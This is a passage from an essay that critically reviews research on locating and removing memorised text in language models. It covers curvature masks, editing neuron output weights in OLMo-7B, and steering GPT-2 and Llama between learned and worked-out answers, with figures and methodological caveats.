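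Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic and recall of facts, like recitation, depend on narrow, specialised directions. They leave open whether the model has memorised sums or calculates them with precise machinery that few texts use. With the mask, a model can lose much of its recitation and keep most of its arithmetic. However, the mask worked poorly on quotations, and the masked model often responded to a memorised prompt by repeating the word "measure". The mask seems to have learned to detect such prompts and disrupt the output, without necessarily removing the memorised passages.

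Accuracy fell more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78% of its original value, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city barely changed. The ordering from rare to common is approximate and comes from an earlier model's training data. This pattern resembles Song and Shmatikov's proposal, with facts in place of words. But the method ranks directions by their average effect over many texts, so directions that matter only for rare facts will almost inevitably rank low. The result shows that such directions exist, but not that rare facts depend on fewer weights than common ones.

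Memorised text and other text both use flat and curved directions, in somewhat different proportions. In one layer, the flattest half of the input directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to other text.

The curvature calculation may not be essential either. Removing the weakest components of the weight matrices instead, a standard compression method that ignores the training data, reduced recitation to 3.0% for web passages and 17.5% for quotations. The curvature method had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. It reduced the share of wrong labels reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised accuracy on unseen images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The simpler method raised accuracy only to 67.8%. Wrong labels were again easier to remove without other losses than natural text.

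Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the passages. When they shifted the start or end of the prompts, the model correctly recited 13.3 tokens on average, up from 6.6.

### Zeroing a neuron or changing its output

Zeroing an MLP neuron removes its whole contribution to the model's internal state. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, kept the activation and changed the outgoing weights $v$ to alter the neuron's effect on one token's score:

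$$v' = v + \frac{\Delta - u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\,u$$

The list $u$ converts the internal state into the token's score, and $\Delta$ is the desired effect on that score per unit of activation. The change to $v$ is the smallest that achieves this effect. They used it either to lower the memorised token's score or to raise the score of a substitute, such as the model's second choice or the end-of-text token.

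To find the neurons, the researchers selected up to five MLP layers that most favoured the memorised token, then up to five important neurons in each. They discarded any neuron whose outgoing weights did not strongly raise or lower that token's score. This left about three neurons per passage, out of the 352,256 MLP neurons in OLMo-7B.

The first version of the paper started from 6,831 supposedly memorised passages. With up to ten neurons per layer, the search found suitable neurons for 6,444 of them, and editing these neurons changed the output in up to 87.9% of these cases. With up to five neurons per layer, editing succeeded in 85.7% of cases, while zeroing the same neurons succeeded in 31.3%. For about 14% of the 6,831 passages, either the search found no suitable neurons or no edit changed the output.

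A revised version showed that the model could not recite most of the 6,831 passages. The researchers had selected them by giving the model the correct earlier tokens at every step, so one wrong prediction could not lead to others. When the model had to continue from its own output, it closely reproduced only 634 passages, 336 of them exactly. The first version had counted an edit as a success if it substantially changed the output, even when the output before the edit did not match the training passage.

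The revised tests use the 634 passages and are stricter, because the model gets 21 attempts at each passage, which counts as recoverable if any attempt comes close to the original. The new editing rule is designed to disturb the scores of other tokens less. To measure side effects, the researchers took other texts in which the model had correctly predicted the tokens being edited and counted how many of these predictions became wrong.

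| Change to OLMo-7B | Passages still recoverable | Correct predictions of the same tokens lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for one token zeroed | 86.9% | 1.7% |
| The same neurons edited | 63.6% | 7.1% |
| Up to 5 neurons for several tokens zeroed | 71.9% | 4.7% |
| The same neurons edited | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Up to 20 changes for several tokens | 2.1% | 53.3% |

*All edits shown lower the memorised tokens' scores.*

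For a single token, the edit made 36% of passages unrecoverable, compared with 13% for zeroing, so the ratio is still nearly three after the correction. The supposed limit of 14% does not hold, because once the researchers could also edit later tokens in a passage, they found suitable neurons for all 634 passages. With 20 changes, all but 13 passages became unrecoverable.

Neurons can help a model recite a passage even if zeroing them doesn't stop the recitation. Suppose the right token's score is 8 points above that of the next most likely token, and one neuron supplies 1 of those points. Zeroing the neuron reduces the lead to 7, so the model still recites the passage. Researchers who judged only by the output would conclude the neuron was irrelevant.

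But the success of the edit doesn't prove that the passage was stored in those neurons either. The first version reversed the neuron's effect and multiplied it by up to 100, so 1 point in favour of the token could become 100 points against it. That would overwhelm anything the other neurons supplied, wherever the passage was stored. As a control, the researchers edited random neurons, and 99.8% of the passages remained recoverable. This control is weaker than it appears, because the size of the edit depends on how much the neuron already affects the token. Random neurons mostly affect it little, so their edits are small.

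The side effects suggest that the edit suppresses individual words more than the memorised passages. With 20 changes per passage, the model lost over half of its correct predictions of the same tokens in other texts. Yet its average loss on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.005, and its accuracy on three standard tests fell by at most 0.6 points. As with the image classifiers, an average can hide severe damage to a few cases.

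Editing only at the rarest tokens in each passage caused much less damage elsewhere (0.9%). However, these edits achieved only 9% of the intended change in score and suppressed few passages, so the low damage is not evidence that rare words have their own neurons.

REVS, an earlier method that makes many more changes but alters the weights less overall, better balanced removing passages against preserving other predictions on this model. In a sample of 100 passages, 28% remained recoverable after REVS, compared with 25% after edits to up to five neurons. Across all the passages, the model lost only 4.1% of its correct predictions of the same tokens after REVS. Small changes in many places can be less destructive than large changes in a few, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few neurons store each passage and nothing else.

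Damage also accumulates across edits. Hakimi and colleagues edited 100 passages in succession, in three different orders, without restoring the weights. Perplexity rose from 16.6 to between 18 and 124 with up to five changes per passage, and to between 25 and 764 with up to 20. With REVS, perplexity rose only to between 18 and 19.

### Steering between a learned answer and a worked-out one

Instead of removing memorised text, researchers can try to switch a model between recalling an answer and working it out. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, did this with two artificial tasks. (These are different researchers from Huang, Yang and Potts, who planted passages in Pythia.)

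In the first task, the model reads a list of facts about people, animals and colours. If Rose is an eagle and is crimson, and Vicky is also an eagle, the model should answer that Vicky is crimson. In training, the name Vicky usually appeared with certain colours, such as red. Answering "red" counts as memorisation and "crimson" as generalisation. In the second task, the model adds four numbers, but when the last two form one of ten specific pairs, it must give a meaningless code instead of the sum.

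"Memorisation" here means giving a learned answer that conflicts with the context or the arithmetic. The term fits the code task even less well, because the first two numbers in the test can be new. When they are, a model that responds to a familiar pair with that pair's code is applying a simple rule to an unfamiliar problem, which is generalisation by the usual definition.

The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch and adapted Llama 3.2 3B by training a small number of added weights. They collected pairs of nearly identical prompts, such as the same facts in a different order, to which a model gave different types of answer. They then calculated the average difference in each unit's activation between the two types. A unit here is one number in a layer's output, not one of the MLP hidden units that most studies call neurons. The researchers selected the 5–10% of units most strongly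 correlated with the type of answer and shifted each in proportion to its average difference.

| Model and task | Learned to worked-out: chosen units | Learned to worked-out: random units | Worked-out to learned: chosen units | Worked-out to learned: random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, colours | 83.7% | 8.4% | 35.8% | 2.3% |
| GPT-2, sums | 70.3% | 6.3% | 67.6% | 0% |
| Llama, colours | 65.9% | 73.2% | 50.9% | 1.8% |
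| Llama, sums | 92.3% | 0% | 66.7% | 0% |

*Share of answers that switched to the intended type.*

The chosen units clearly carry information about which answer GPT-2 will give. The controls give weaker support for this claim in Llama. In the colour task, shifting random units produced more worked-out answers than shifting the chosen ones. In the sums task, shifting random units always produced an answer that was neither memorised nor worked out.

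Huang, Fu and colleagues conclude that generalisation is robust and memorisation fragile, partly because they misread one of their own figures. In GPT-2's colour task, 86.8% of memorised answers stayed the same under random shifts, modestly below the 95.2% for worked-out answers. They report that only 8.4% of memorised answers were stable, but that is the share that switched to the worked-out answer. Llama's colour task supports their conclusion better, with 12.2% of memorised answers and 96.4% of worked-out answers unchanged.

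If the chosen units controlled memorisation in general, those found in one task should also work in the other. Units from the sums task switched 65.9% of memorised colour answers to worked-out ones, but only 22.8% of worked-out colour answers to memorised ones. Units from the colour task switched 15.4% and 9.3% of answers in the sums task in the same two directions. Much of what the researchers found is therefore specific to the task.

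The experiment also can't show where a model stores its learned answers, because the intervention adds a signal instead of removing one. The added signal may favour one of two answers that the rest of the network has already computed. The researchers did not test how shifting up to a tenth of the units affected the model's other abilities.
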